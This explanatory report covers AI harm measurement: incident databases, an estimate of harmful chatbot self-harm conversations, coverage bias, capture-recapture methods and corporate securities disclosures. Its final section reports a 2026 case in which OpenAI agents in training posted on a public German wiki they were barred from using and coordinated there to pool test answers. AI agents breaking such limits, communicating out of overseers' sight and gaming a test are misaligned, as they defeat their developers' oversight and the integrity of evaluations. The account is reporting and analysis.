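### An estimate from outside the databases

Mengesha and colleagues sort evidence into four tiers. In Tier 1, an authoritative source has measured the quantity directly, as with compulsory crash reports. In Tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources. In Tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. In Tier 4, the analyst gives no estimate because the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. Each result uses one estimate for harm and one for exposure, and the weaker of the two sets the confidence in the result.

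Nobody publishes a direct count of harmful chatbot conversations, so the paper uses Tier 2. It starts with the number of weekly ChatGPT users, takes the 18% who live in the United States, and scales up for other chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gives about 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, about 51,000 US users a week had such a conversation at the start of the period and 365,000 at the end. The weekly figures add up to about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

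The last input was the share of these conversations in which the chatbot responded badly. This was inferred from OpenAI's test results for successive models as 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The resulting estimates were 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The rate of harm is the number of harmful conversations divided by the number of relevant ones:

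2024: 2.4 million ÷ 4 million = 0.60

2025: 4 million ÷ 12 million = 0.33

Total harm rose by two-thirds, even though the rate of harm per conversation fell by almost half, because the number of conversations tripled. The rate fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level, and 3 × 0.56 is about 1.67. On these figures the average conversation had become safer, although a reader who knew only the rise in total harm might conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous.

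Yearly totals also hide a fall in the second half of 2025. On the study's assumptions, about 31,000 conversations a week went badly in January 2024 (60% of 51,000). The number rose until July 2025 as more people used chatbots, then fell to about 29,000 by December 2025 (8% of 365,000). The total for 2025 was still much higher than for 2024. The study acknowledges that its method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

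### Four trajectories and a weight of 58.6%

The framework turns the two trends into one of four labels.

| | Rate of harm rises | Rate of harm falls |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falls | Concentrating | Receding |

Each label has a suggested response. An escalating harm needs urgent attention, and a concentrating harm needs protection for the smaller group still exposed. For a mitigating harm, the recommendation is continued monitoring in case the safeguards stop working. A receding harm may need no new action. If either trend is too uncertain, the harm is unclassifiable.

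Mengesha and colleagues classified chatbot self-harm as mitigating, with a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. To calculate these weights, they assumed with 95% confidence that each harm estimate was within a factor of two of the true value and each exposure estimate within a factor of 1.5. A program then repeatedly drew random values reflecting this uncertainty and classified each draw.

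The 58.6% is the weight given to the "mitigating" label after a penalty for disagreement about the direction. Under the study's formulas, about 82% of the random draws come out as mitigating and 14% as escalating. To apply the penalty, the program subtracts the 14 from the 82, treats only the remaining 68% or so as classifiable, and divides that between the two labels in their original proportions. The published weight is therefore lower than the 82% from the simulation, and it could easily be mistaken for the probability that the rate fell.

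But the simulation is only as reliable as its error margins, which the authors describe as rough estimates. It also draws harm and exposure independently, even though the authors calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a failure share. If they overestimated the number of users, both figures are too high by the same proportion, and the rate does not change. The uncertainty about the rate therefore comes almost entirely from the failure shares.

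Incident data are better for self-driving cars because US manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The authors estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5, and the "mitigating" classification received a weight of 91%. The mileage is partly guesswork, since the authors extrapolated it from milestones announced by the robotaxi company Waymo. The authors could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, or deepfake investment scams.

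### Company figures as a measure of all chatbots

The 2024 rate of 0.60 is an assumption that 60% of responses were bad. The 2025 rate is an average of the three assumed shares, weighted by the number of conversations in each part of the year. Neither rate uses incident records, so the finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is based on OpenAI's test results.

OpenAI warns against using the results in this way because it chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, and it states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. If ChatGPT handled ordinary conversations better than these hard ones, the true number of harmful conversations was well below 4 million. OpenAI's standard is also stricter than the study's question, since an answer can fall short of the standard without encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it.

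The comparison between models may also be distorted. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built a related set of tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. A new model will tend to look better on such cases even if it is no better overall, because some of the older models' failures may have been due to chance.

Other results from OpenAI suggest a smaller improvement. The study's shares imply that bad answers became 87% less common between GPT-4o, the older model, and the GPT-5 update of October 2025. Clinicians who compared the two models on difficult self-harm conversations found a 52% reduction. If the failure share had fallen by 52% in August and stayed there, the rate for 2025 would have been about 0.43 rather than 0.33. That is still below 0.60, so the direction of the change would be the same, but the number of harmful conversations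 would have more than doubled, to about 5 million.

OpenAI's estimate from real traffic is more favourable to the study. Bad answers on self-harm fell by an estimated 65% between the August and October versions of GPT-5, close to the study's assumed fall from 20% to 8% (a 60% reduction). OpenAI gave no such estimate for the earlier and larger drop from 60% to 20%.

The authors also applied OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot. ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so this assumption mattered more in 2025 than in 2024. As of May 2026, Google had not released comparable data for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented personas, had 45 million monthly users in 2025. It is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the prominent suicide cases.

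If other chatbots had handled a third of the relevant conversations in 2025 and had not improved at all, the overall rate would have been about 0.42, still lower than in 2024. But the average could hide a growing danger to teenagers on one platform. The paper acknowledges this and suggests separate analyses of teenagers and of persona chatbots.

The 0.15% is a single estimate from October 2025, which the analysis applies to all 24 months. OpenAI expects the figure may change materially as its methods and users change. An error in the estimate would alter the number of conversations much more than the rate. It could change the conclusion about exposure only if the share of users in crisis had fallen by about two-thirds in a year, which seems unlikely.

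The evidence that the rate fell is fairly good for ChatGPT but thin for its competitors, and the figure of 4 million could easily be several times too high. All the evidence on how well ChatGPT responded comes from OpenAI, which several families are suing over those responses. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that measuring harms this private requires surveys and data from the companies. The evidence would be more convincing if outside clinicians graded a random sample of real conversations each year by the same standard, with users' privacy protected.

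### Biases that change over time

The paper defends comparisons between years by arguing that a stable bias cancels out. If a database captures 1% of harms in both years, each count is far too low, but the ratio between them is correct. The recorded ratio is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the shares captured in the two years. If the AIID had captured twice as large a share of self-harm cases in 2025 as in 2024, its sixfold rise from 2 to 12 would reflect only a threefold rise in actual cases.

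The share of cases that were captured probably did change. TIME attributed part of the recent growth in AIID incidents to greater media attention. After the first lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, journalists had more reason to ask whether a chatbot was involved in later deaths, and families had more reason to search a phone for chatbot conversations. As a result, more cases would be reported even if the number of cases stayed the same.

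Database editors also change how they search for incidents. In early 2026 Atherton ran concentrated searches for incidents the AIID had missed, especially in media outside the English-speaking world. These searches improve the collection but make its trends harder to interpret, because a country's count can jump when an editor starts looking there.

AIM made a larger change between the two years in the self-harm study. In November 2024 it switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models for classifying stories. The OECD says it is still reprocessing the earlier records with the new method. Some of the rise from 8 records to 77 may therefore come from the switch. An analyst could test this by running both methods on the same month of news.

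## Harms, countries and victims that the records miss

Nobody has a complete list of AI harms to check the databases against, so researchers look for coverage bias indirectly. They count which countries and companies appear most often, or compare the records with what newspapers, academics and developers write about AI risks. Most of the results have more than one possible explanation.

### Countries and companies

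The United States accounted for 424 of the 905 incidents (46.9%) in the AIAAIC Repository on 5 May 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene's *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). The United Kingdom accounted for 6.5% and China for 5.9%. India, with about four times the population of the United States, accounted for 2.3%.

The AIID had no field for countries, so Agarwal and Nene listed the organisations that had deployed the systems. Tesla was the deployer in 39 of the 657 incidents, Facebook in 36 and Google in 28. The deployer was unknown in 23.

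These uneven shares do not prove bias, because incident counts also depend on exposure to AI. If people in one country use AI ten times as much as people in another, and the systems are equally dangerous in both, a perfect database would show ten times as many incidents in the first.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that 18% of ChatGPT's weekly users are American. If ChatGPT use reflected all AI use, the United States would have about 2.6 times as many AIAAIC incidents as its AI use would predict. But ChatGPT use is a poor measure here because AIAAIC also covers driver assistance, facial recognition and many other systems. AIAAIC's country field can also refer to where an incident originated or where it mainly took effect, so some harm to people elsewhere may count as American. The true distortion could be larger or smaller than 2.6.

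The same caution applies to companies. Tesla has sold millions of cars with driver assistance and Facebook has billions of users, so both would appear often even in an unbiased database.

Even with good exposure data, a company's share of incident reports can be hard to interpret. Waymo accounts for 68% of the crash reports that operators of self-driving cars have filed with the US road-safety regulator, but only about 49% of the industry's miles as of May 2025, according to Mengesha and colleagues. That would mean Waymo has about 2.2 times as many reports per mile as its competitors combined. Its cars may crash more often or drive in busier streets, or the company may report crashes more diligently. The two shares may also cover slightly different periods.

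A newer snapshot gives a different ranking of companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM as they stood in early September 2026 and found 9,001 incidents since 2016. AIM contributed 6,129 of these, although 9,218 of its records were already labelled as incidents by the spring. The rest were mostly hazards, duplicates, or cases that were also in the other two databases.

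In the merged collection, OpenAI had more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. The spread of chatbots probably explains much of OpenAI's rise since 2024, when it had 20 incidents in the AIID. But the two studies also used different counting methods. Agarwal and Nene counted only deployers, while Allmendinger and colleagues also counted companies that provided the system. They included subsidiaries too, so Alphabet's total includes incidents involving Waymo and YouTube.

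The databases' sources are better evidence of a geographical bias. The eight outlets that had supplied the most AIID reports by May 2024 were all American or British, led by the Guardian with 143 and The Verge with 95. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that large, English-speaking organisations are over-represented in their data. This evidence shows where the databases' editors and contributors have been looking, but not how many incidents the databases miss elsewhere.

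### What newspapers choose to cover

Newspapers do not cover all AI risks equally, and their priorities differ between countries. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The study used a language model to find articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that described a negative effect of AI, and to sort those effects into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The final sample had 12,385 articles.

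Socioeconomic and environmental risks, such as job losses and inequality, appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 25.9% of the Israeli articles and 15.5% of the Indian ones. The least covered domain in every country was people's overreliance on AI and loss of control over their own decisions, which appeared in about 9% of articles overall.

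In the United States, coverage also varied with an outlet's politics. Discrimination and toxic content featured in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% from left-wing ones, but the two groups often covered different problems. Right-wing outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that disadvantaged applicants of colour. Socioeconomic and environmental risks featured in 25.7% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.7% from left-wing ones.

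The American comparison relies on only about 460 articles from right-wing outlets. The researchers could retrieve the text of only 17.5% of the articles they selected, partly because of paywalls, so the study mostly describes free news.

Only part of this slant carries over to an incident database. If a left-wing paper and a right-wing paper both report a wrongful arrest, the AIID still has one record of it. The slant matters more when only one side reports an event. None of the eight outlets that supplied the most AIID reports is conservative, so the database may miss some incidents that mainly conservative papers cover. Nobody appears to have tested this.

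In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos applied a similar method to 16,312 articles from 27 countries. About half (50.6%) discussed societal risks, which include job losses and political deception, while only 1.9% discussed environmental risks. The ranking of risks by coverage was broadly similar across regions, although African outlets gave societal risks the most attention (55.6%).

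The language model classified these articles less accurately than those in the six-country study, so small regional differences are unreliable. Because both studies used only English-language articles, they cannot show what Hausa, Hindi or Arabic newspapers report. An English-speaking editor would be most likely to miss incidents reported in those newspapers.

### Slow, private and concealed harms

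Some harms produce no event for a newspaper to report. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No resident can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern.

Coverage bias strongly affects the records of harm to children. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 child-related incidents: 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Two researchers independently classified most of the cases and then settled their disagreements. Sexualised images and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, about a third, while addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79, or 6%.

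Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that sexualisation does more harm than dependence on AI. The creation of a fake nude image of a pupil is a discrete event that can involve a school, the police and the press. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make such images of their classmates, and the case became international news. Dependence on a chatbot develops gradually and in private, and parents may see only a child who spends a lot of time on the phone.

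Slow harms that enter the records often do so because they ended in a sudden harm. One of the study's cases is a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The researchers classified the harm as loss of life. If he had survived, his attachment to the chatbot might never have appeared in any database.

None of the 1,331 incidents includes a child's own account. Each case reached the databases through a journalist, lawyer, regulator, company or other third party, so adults decided which experiences counted as harm. The study did not record countries and relied mainly on English-language sources, so it cannot show where children are missing from the records. Because 86% of the cases came from AIM, the results partly reflect what AIM's software selects.

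Incident databases can miss harms that people have reason to conceal. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC involving systems that generate text, images, audio or video. They point out that students and employees who use AI against the rules have good reason to hide it, and that companies have little incentive to publish problems they find during development. Sensational and easily understood harms, such as deepfake impersonations, may be over-reported.

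Gaps in the records affect conclusions about who is harmed. Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents. But they note that users may bear many of the cumulative harms that incident databases tend to miss, including addiction, isolation and weaker critical thinking. If researchers could count those harms, users might make up a much larger share of the victims.

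The study may overstate some harms too. If a report did not say how an incident ended, the researchers assumed the worst plausible outcome. In one case, a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, and the researchers treated the decision as a mistake, although the dog may have been beyond help.

A victim's resources may also affect the record. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users, such as a formal investigation rather than a blog post. An investigation produces documents that editors can cite, so a harmed company may end up with a fuller record than a harmed person.

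### How the MIT repository selects its risks

The MIT AI Risk Repository can be used to look for harms that the news misses, because its risks come from published classifications rather than from reported events. Its team sorts each risk by cause and by domain. The cause covers whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each risk falls into one of seven domains, which are divided into 24 narrower types.

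The domains come from a classification by Google DeepMind researchers. The MIT team adjusted this scheme to fit the risks it had extracted and added a seventh domain for safety failures and technical limitations.

A risk must appear in a published framework to enter the repository, which favours people who write frameworks. The same risk can also appear many times if several documents mention it. The number of entries on a topic therefore measures how often experts have written about it and is a poor guide to how likely or severe the harm is.

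The six-country news study used the MIT repository's domains because they combined 56 classifications by teams from several countries. In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues chose a different scheme and cited the repository among expert classifications that may have selection bias and under-represent global perspectives. These positions are compatible, because combining many classifications reduces the influence of any one team but cannot correct a bias that most of the teams share.

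The repository is not fully independent of the incident databases either, since the analysis of 499 incidents it added in December 2025 is apparently the one by Li and colleagues. As it adds more such documents, its contents may resemble the news more closely, and it will become less useful as a check on the databases.

### Risks in writing and harms on record

Developers publish a third set of risks in model cards, short documents that describe an AI model and its limitations. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) uses the cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as of July 2024. It compares the risks in these cards with 967 risks from the MIT repository and 869 incidents from the AIID. The table gives each domain's share of each collection, for the five domains where the paper reports all three figures.

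| Domain | Model cards | MIT repository | AIID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Experts write about socioeconomic and environmental harm far more often than it appears in the AIID. Rao and colleagues suggest that such harms develop slowly and are harder to trace. Lack of press attention cannot fully explain the gap, because this domain appeared in 37.3% of the American articles in the six-country news study. Journalists often write about AI and jobs, but usually as a trend or a forecast, which is hard to enter as a single event. More news sources would therefore do little to close the gap, and labour statistics and electricity data would be more useful.

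Some of the risks in the repository may not have happened yet, and others may never happen, so the gap between 18% and 4% does not mean that the AIID misses three-quarters of these harms. One environmental harm could also affect more people than a hundred deepfakes.

Fraud shows the opposite pattern. Malicious use, mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, accounts for 22% of AIID incidents but only 4% of the risks in model cards. Rao and colleagues regard this gap as a blind spot among experts. Over-reporting could also explain it, since Li and colleagues expect deepfakes to attract too much coverage. Both explanations could be true, and records from banks or consumer-protection agencies would help to show how much each contributes.

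Security vulnerabilities and attacks make up 6% of the repository's risks but 1% of AIID incidents. Leaks of private information make up similar shares of both, at 6% and 7% respectively. A leak has victims who may complain, while a researcher who finds a vulnerability may report it privately before anyone exploits it.

Model cards are weak evidence of what developers worry about. Only 14% of the 461,181 cards had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. The comparison includes the copies, so a warning that hundreds of developers pasted from one popular model's card is counted hundreds of times. More than 50,000 of the cards still had the template's placeholder text asking for the risks.

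The comparison also depends on a language model's classifications, which matched the MIT team's labels 83% of the time. Most of the model's errors involved malicious use, misinformation and safety failures, so the difference between 17% and 22% for malicious use is much less reliable than the difference between 18% and 4% for socioeconomic harm.

Incident records can also reveal harms that experts had overlooked. Li and colleagues identified a harm, "overburdening ecosystems", that was missing from the earlier classifications they reviewed. Several magazines had received so many poor AI-generated stories that they stopped accepting online submissions.

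### Estimating the unrecorded share from overlap

In principle, researchers can use the overlap between two databases to estimate how many incidents both missed. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture, after the way biologists count animals such as fish. Biologists mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second.

Suppose database A has 1,000 incidents, database B has 800, and 80 appear in both. Database A then has a tenth of the incidents in B. If B is a fair sample of all incidents, A must also have about a tenth of the total, which is therefore about 10,000. In general, if n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two databases and m is the overlap, the estimated total is

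N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

Health researchers use more elaborate versions of this method. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) applied it to cases of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. After correction for missed cases, the yearly rate rose from 0.57 to 0.76 per 100,000 among those who had deployed to the Gulf, and from 0.38 to 0.44 among those who had not. The recorded cases had understated the difference between the groups because a larger share of the deployed group's cases was missing. Comparisons between countries or companies based on AI incident databases could be wrong for the same reason.

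The corrected figures depend on the statistical model. Six models put the number of cases among deployed personnel at anywhere from 40 to 53.

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) is a closer parallel because it deals with incidents rather than patients. It estimates how many incidents and deaths no system reported, based on which systems reported each known incident and how many people died in it. An AI version could estimate the number of people harmed, but only if the databases more consistently recorded how many people each incident harmed.

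No such estimate appears to exist for AI incidents. The main obstacle is that the simple formula assumes that appearing in one database does not make an incident more likely to appear in the other. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and AIM probably share many of their sources. An incident has almost no chance of entering either database unless it made the news.

This makes the estimate too low. Suppose again that there are 10,000 incidents, but only 2,000 reach the news. Database A picks up 1,000 of those and database B picks up 800, each independently of the other. Since A has half the incidents in the news, it has about half of those in B, so the overlap is 400 instead of 80. The formula now gives

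1,000 × 800 ÷ 400 = 2,000.

The method gives the correct number of incidents in the news, 2,000, but leaves out the other 8,000. Together the databases have 1,400 different incidents, so an analyst who trusted the method would conclude that they cover 70% of all incidents, when they cover 14%.

Real databases would probably do worse, because both tend to pick the most prominent news stories, which increases the overlap further. They also copy from each other. Agarwal and Nene list AIAAIC among the AIID's main contributors, with 25 incidents.

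Other errors raise the estimate. Two databases may describe the same event so differently that an analyst fails to match the records. If the analyst in the example found only 200 of the 400 matches, the estimate would double to 4,000. Differences in scope also raise the estimate, since AIAAIC includes controversies that the AIID would reject. An analyst would need to restrict both databases to events that meet a common definition before counting the overlap.

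Some studies do not match records across databases. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* combined 9,705 records from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM without removing duplicates across them. Allmendinger and colleagues did match records across the three databases, so a first estimate may now require little extra work. It would be best read as an estimate of how many AI incidents reach the press, even with a third news-based database, because all three would miss the same unreported events.

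Sources that do not depend on journalists, such as court files, complaints to regulators or compulsory crash reports, would be more informative. Crash reports already allow a rough estimate for self-driving cars. The US regulator recorded 1,021 crashes in 2025, while the AIID added about 500 incidents of every kind between March 2025 and spring 2026. Even if all 500 had been self-driving car crashes from 2025, about half the crashes would have no record of their own. Many of the crashes were minor collisions that few editors would want to include, and some may appear twice in the regulator's data. The AIID's coverage of less conspicuous harms is probably worse.

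## What AI companies disclose: securities filings and the 2026 wiki incident

A company often knows that its AI system has failed before journalists do, so its disclosures could fill some of the gaps in the databases. Few laws require companies to publish this information, but US securities law is a partial exception. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks in public filings and can be held liable for misleading statements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, hold or sell the company's shares.

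The share of companies that mention AI risk in their securities filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of more than 7,000 companies. Many of the warnings were generic. Allmendinger and colleagues compared such warnings with the harms in the incident databases.

### Matching incidents with filings

The researchers began the comparison with 9,001 incidents they had merged from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. Of these, 6,771 involved no SEC-registered company, and another 329 lacked a suitable filing from before or after the incident. This left 1,901 incidents, about a fifth of the total. The researchers also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies.

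The study matched incidents to filings by risk type. A language model labelled each incident and each passage about AI in the filings with one of the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository, such as discrimination or false information. A person labelled 100 incidents and 100 passages as a check and mostly agreed with the model.

The researchers then checked whether the company had disclosed the incident's risk type before the incident began, and whether it did so in its next regular filing. They also counted a report of the incident in a filing between the regular ones as disclosure afterwards.

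| Outcome | Before the incident | After the incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Disclosed | Disclosed | 845 | 44.5% |
| Eventually disclosed | Not disclosed | Disclosed | 99 | 5.2% |
| Dropped | Disclosed | Not disclosed | 7 | 0.4% |
| Missed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The incident counts as covered because Alphabet warned of "harmful content" from AI in its annual reports just before and just after it.

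In August 2023, Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, posted an unintelligible image that alarmed some users. Its owner, Snap, had not mentioned AI harms in its annual report that February but did in October, so the incident counts as eventually disclosed. In the same passage, Snap mentioned that a British privacy regulator was investigating My AI. That investigation may have had more to do with the new warning than the image did.

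In December 2018, for example, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon named no AI harm in its annual reports before or after the incident.

Leaving an incident out of a securities filing does not necessarily break the law. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident at a company as large as Amazon may not be material to investors, however serious it was for the people hurt.

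### Covered incidents seldom appear in the filings

An incident can count as covered even if the company never mentioned it. After 378 of the 845 covered incidents, the company left its warning unchanged, and after another 368 it changed the wording but added nothing about that type of risk. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings.

Meta's response to an April 2026 incident is typical. Hackers tricked its AI support assistant into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. In January, Meta had warned that its AI work "may introduce additional risks and vulnerabilities". Its 30 April filing changed "may introduce" to "have introduced", but the revised passage does not mention the assistant or the hijacked accounts.

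Filings' coverage of incidents has improved since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share of incidents they missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that demeaned groups of people, the missed share fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since then.

Companies' own AI incidents seem to have prompted few of their new risk disclosures. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases in which a company began disclosing a new type of AI risk. Only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type involving the same company, while 27% came in the first quarter of 2024 alone, the first annual reporting season after ChatGPT had been available for a full year. Most companies apparently added warnings because AI had become a prominent topic. Once a company has a broader warning in place, later incidents count as "covered" rather than "missed", even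 if the company tells investors nothing about them.

### Technical failures and harm to society

Disclosure varied greatly with the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system malfunctions, gives false information or comes under attack. They did so for only four of 169 incidents (2%) involving social system harms, which means damage to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

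One of the other 165 also involved Alphabet. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms reportedly cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, threatening their income and press freedom. Alphabet disclosed no matching risk type before or after.

The researchers argue that companies disclose a harm in their filings when someone can make them pay for it. People can sue a company that violates their privacy, but they can seldom sue over damage to public debate. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding that disclosure of discrimination and privacy incidents falls between the two extremes. However, the study measured only disclosures, so it cannot show whether the harms missing from filings cost the companies little or a lot.

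Tesla, which had warned of crashes involving driver assistance before most of its incidents occurred, explains only part of the gap. Alphabet had previously disclosed the risk type for 66% of its system failures but none of its social system harms, and Microsoft had done so for 60% and none, respectively.

The size of the gap depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. They repeated the comparison using the MIT repository's seven broad domains, and then again, counting a warning about any AI harm as a match.

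| What counts as a match | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk type (24 types) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Same domain (7 domains) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Allmendinger and colleagues prefer the 24 types because the seven broad domains combine very different harms. Under the domains, a warning about a chatbot's factual errors would count as disclosure of harm to the news media. This is a good reason, but the 24 types may favor vague warnings about errors, which easily fit a technical category, over vague warnings about society, which fit none of the social ones. Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" was enough to cover an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up. Alphabet wrote in its annual report for 2023 that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society", but this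 did not cover the harm to Turkish media. The true difference in what companies tell investors may therefore be smaller than 67% against 2%, although social harms were missed more often at every level of detail.

Matching by type favors companies in other cases. Two language models compared 94 covered incidents with the matching passages, and each classified 89 of the passages as describing the kind of harm that had occurred. But one model classified 43 of its 89 as general statements about the company's AI or about another system. A stricter test would have changed many incidents from "covered" to "missed".

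### Which incidents the comparison leaves out

All 1,901 incidents come from databases that rely mainly on news, so the study has the same coverage bias and cannot include failures that companies kept secret. In a complete list of incidents, the share that companies reported themselves would probably be lower than 1.7%.

The need to identify a company distorts the sample further. Malicious use accounts for 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 matched incidents. Nearly half of the malicious cases have no recorded provider or deployer of the system. Victims of deepfake scams, for example, often do not know which company's software the scammer used. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents, so the results are weak evidence about smaller firms.

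Dates are also uncertain. For 865 of the matched incidents, the researchers knew only the database date, not when the harm began. A late date can credit a company with a warning it published after the harm had started. When the researchers used database dates for every incident, the missed share fell only slightly, to 47%, so this problem does not change the main result.

### Four incidents out of 307

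Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, asked the narrower question of whether investors could find a specific incident in a company's filings. They took AIID incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 and could link 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched the company's filings from the 12 months after each incident.

Companies described the specific incident in four cases (1.3%). In three more, they reported a lawsuit or other legal consequence without clearly describing the event behind it. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general language about a similar technology or harm, and that language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of them. For the remaining 22, the filings contained nothing relevant.

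The few incidents that companies disclosed tended to involve large sums or formal legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million related to its robotaxi business, Cruise. Companies were not clearly more likely to disclose incidents that caused severe harm, but with only seven cases, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

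Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the 300 other incidents to check for disclosures that their search had overlooked, and found none. They calculated that the search could still have missed disclosures for up to about 7% of the 300. That would raise the number of disclosed incidents from seven to roughly 29, still less than a tenth of the sample.

The two studies have similar results, 1.3% and 1.7%, but they do not independently confirm each other, because both use AIID incidents and the same large technology companies dominate both samples. Both also covered only securities filings, so a company that described a failure on its website or in a press release, but not in a filing, would be counted as not disclosing it.

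### Thousands of edits on a German wiki

OpenAI was not an SEC registrant in Allmendinger and colleagues' data. In 2026, one of its incidents became public without a securities filing or a company announcement.

The incident involved AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI was training these agents on some kind of web research test. They were not supposed to write anything on the public internet, but they began to post on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site about programming. Users can edit its pages directly, as on Wikipedia, but the technology site TechSpot pointed out after some confusion that DseWiki is not part of Wikipedia.

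The agents first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, according to the technology site tbreak. Activity rose sharply in June, when the agents began to use the wiki to address one another and pool their answers to the test.

Reuters reported a total of more than 15,000 edits. Other reports gave higher figures because they counted different things. Researchers investigating the case found about 17,000 suspected agent edits on DseWiki and about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

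Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that DseWiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June. But the public learned nothing until outside researchers came across the pages in late August. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published their findings on about 4 September, and Reuters reported the story at the same time.

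### How the researchers identified OpenAI

The wiki kept a public history of its edits, so the researchers could reconstruct thousands of messages months later. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OAIResearchMar26". Almost all the suspected edits (98.5%) came from addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. The researchers also found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from internet addresses associated with OpenAI. They inferred that OpenAI employees had probably found out and shut the agents down.

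Each piece of this evidence could have had an innocent explanation, since anyone can choose an account name that mentions OpenAI and many organisations rent computers from Azure. Together, the evidence made a strong circumstantial case, but the attribution became certain only when OpenAI confirmed the incident.

### What OpenAI admitted and denied

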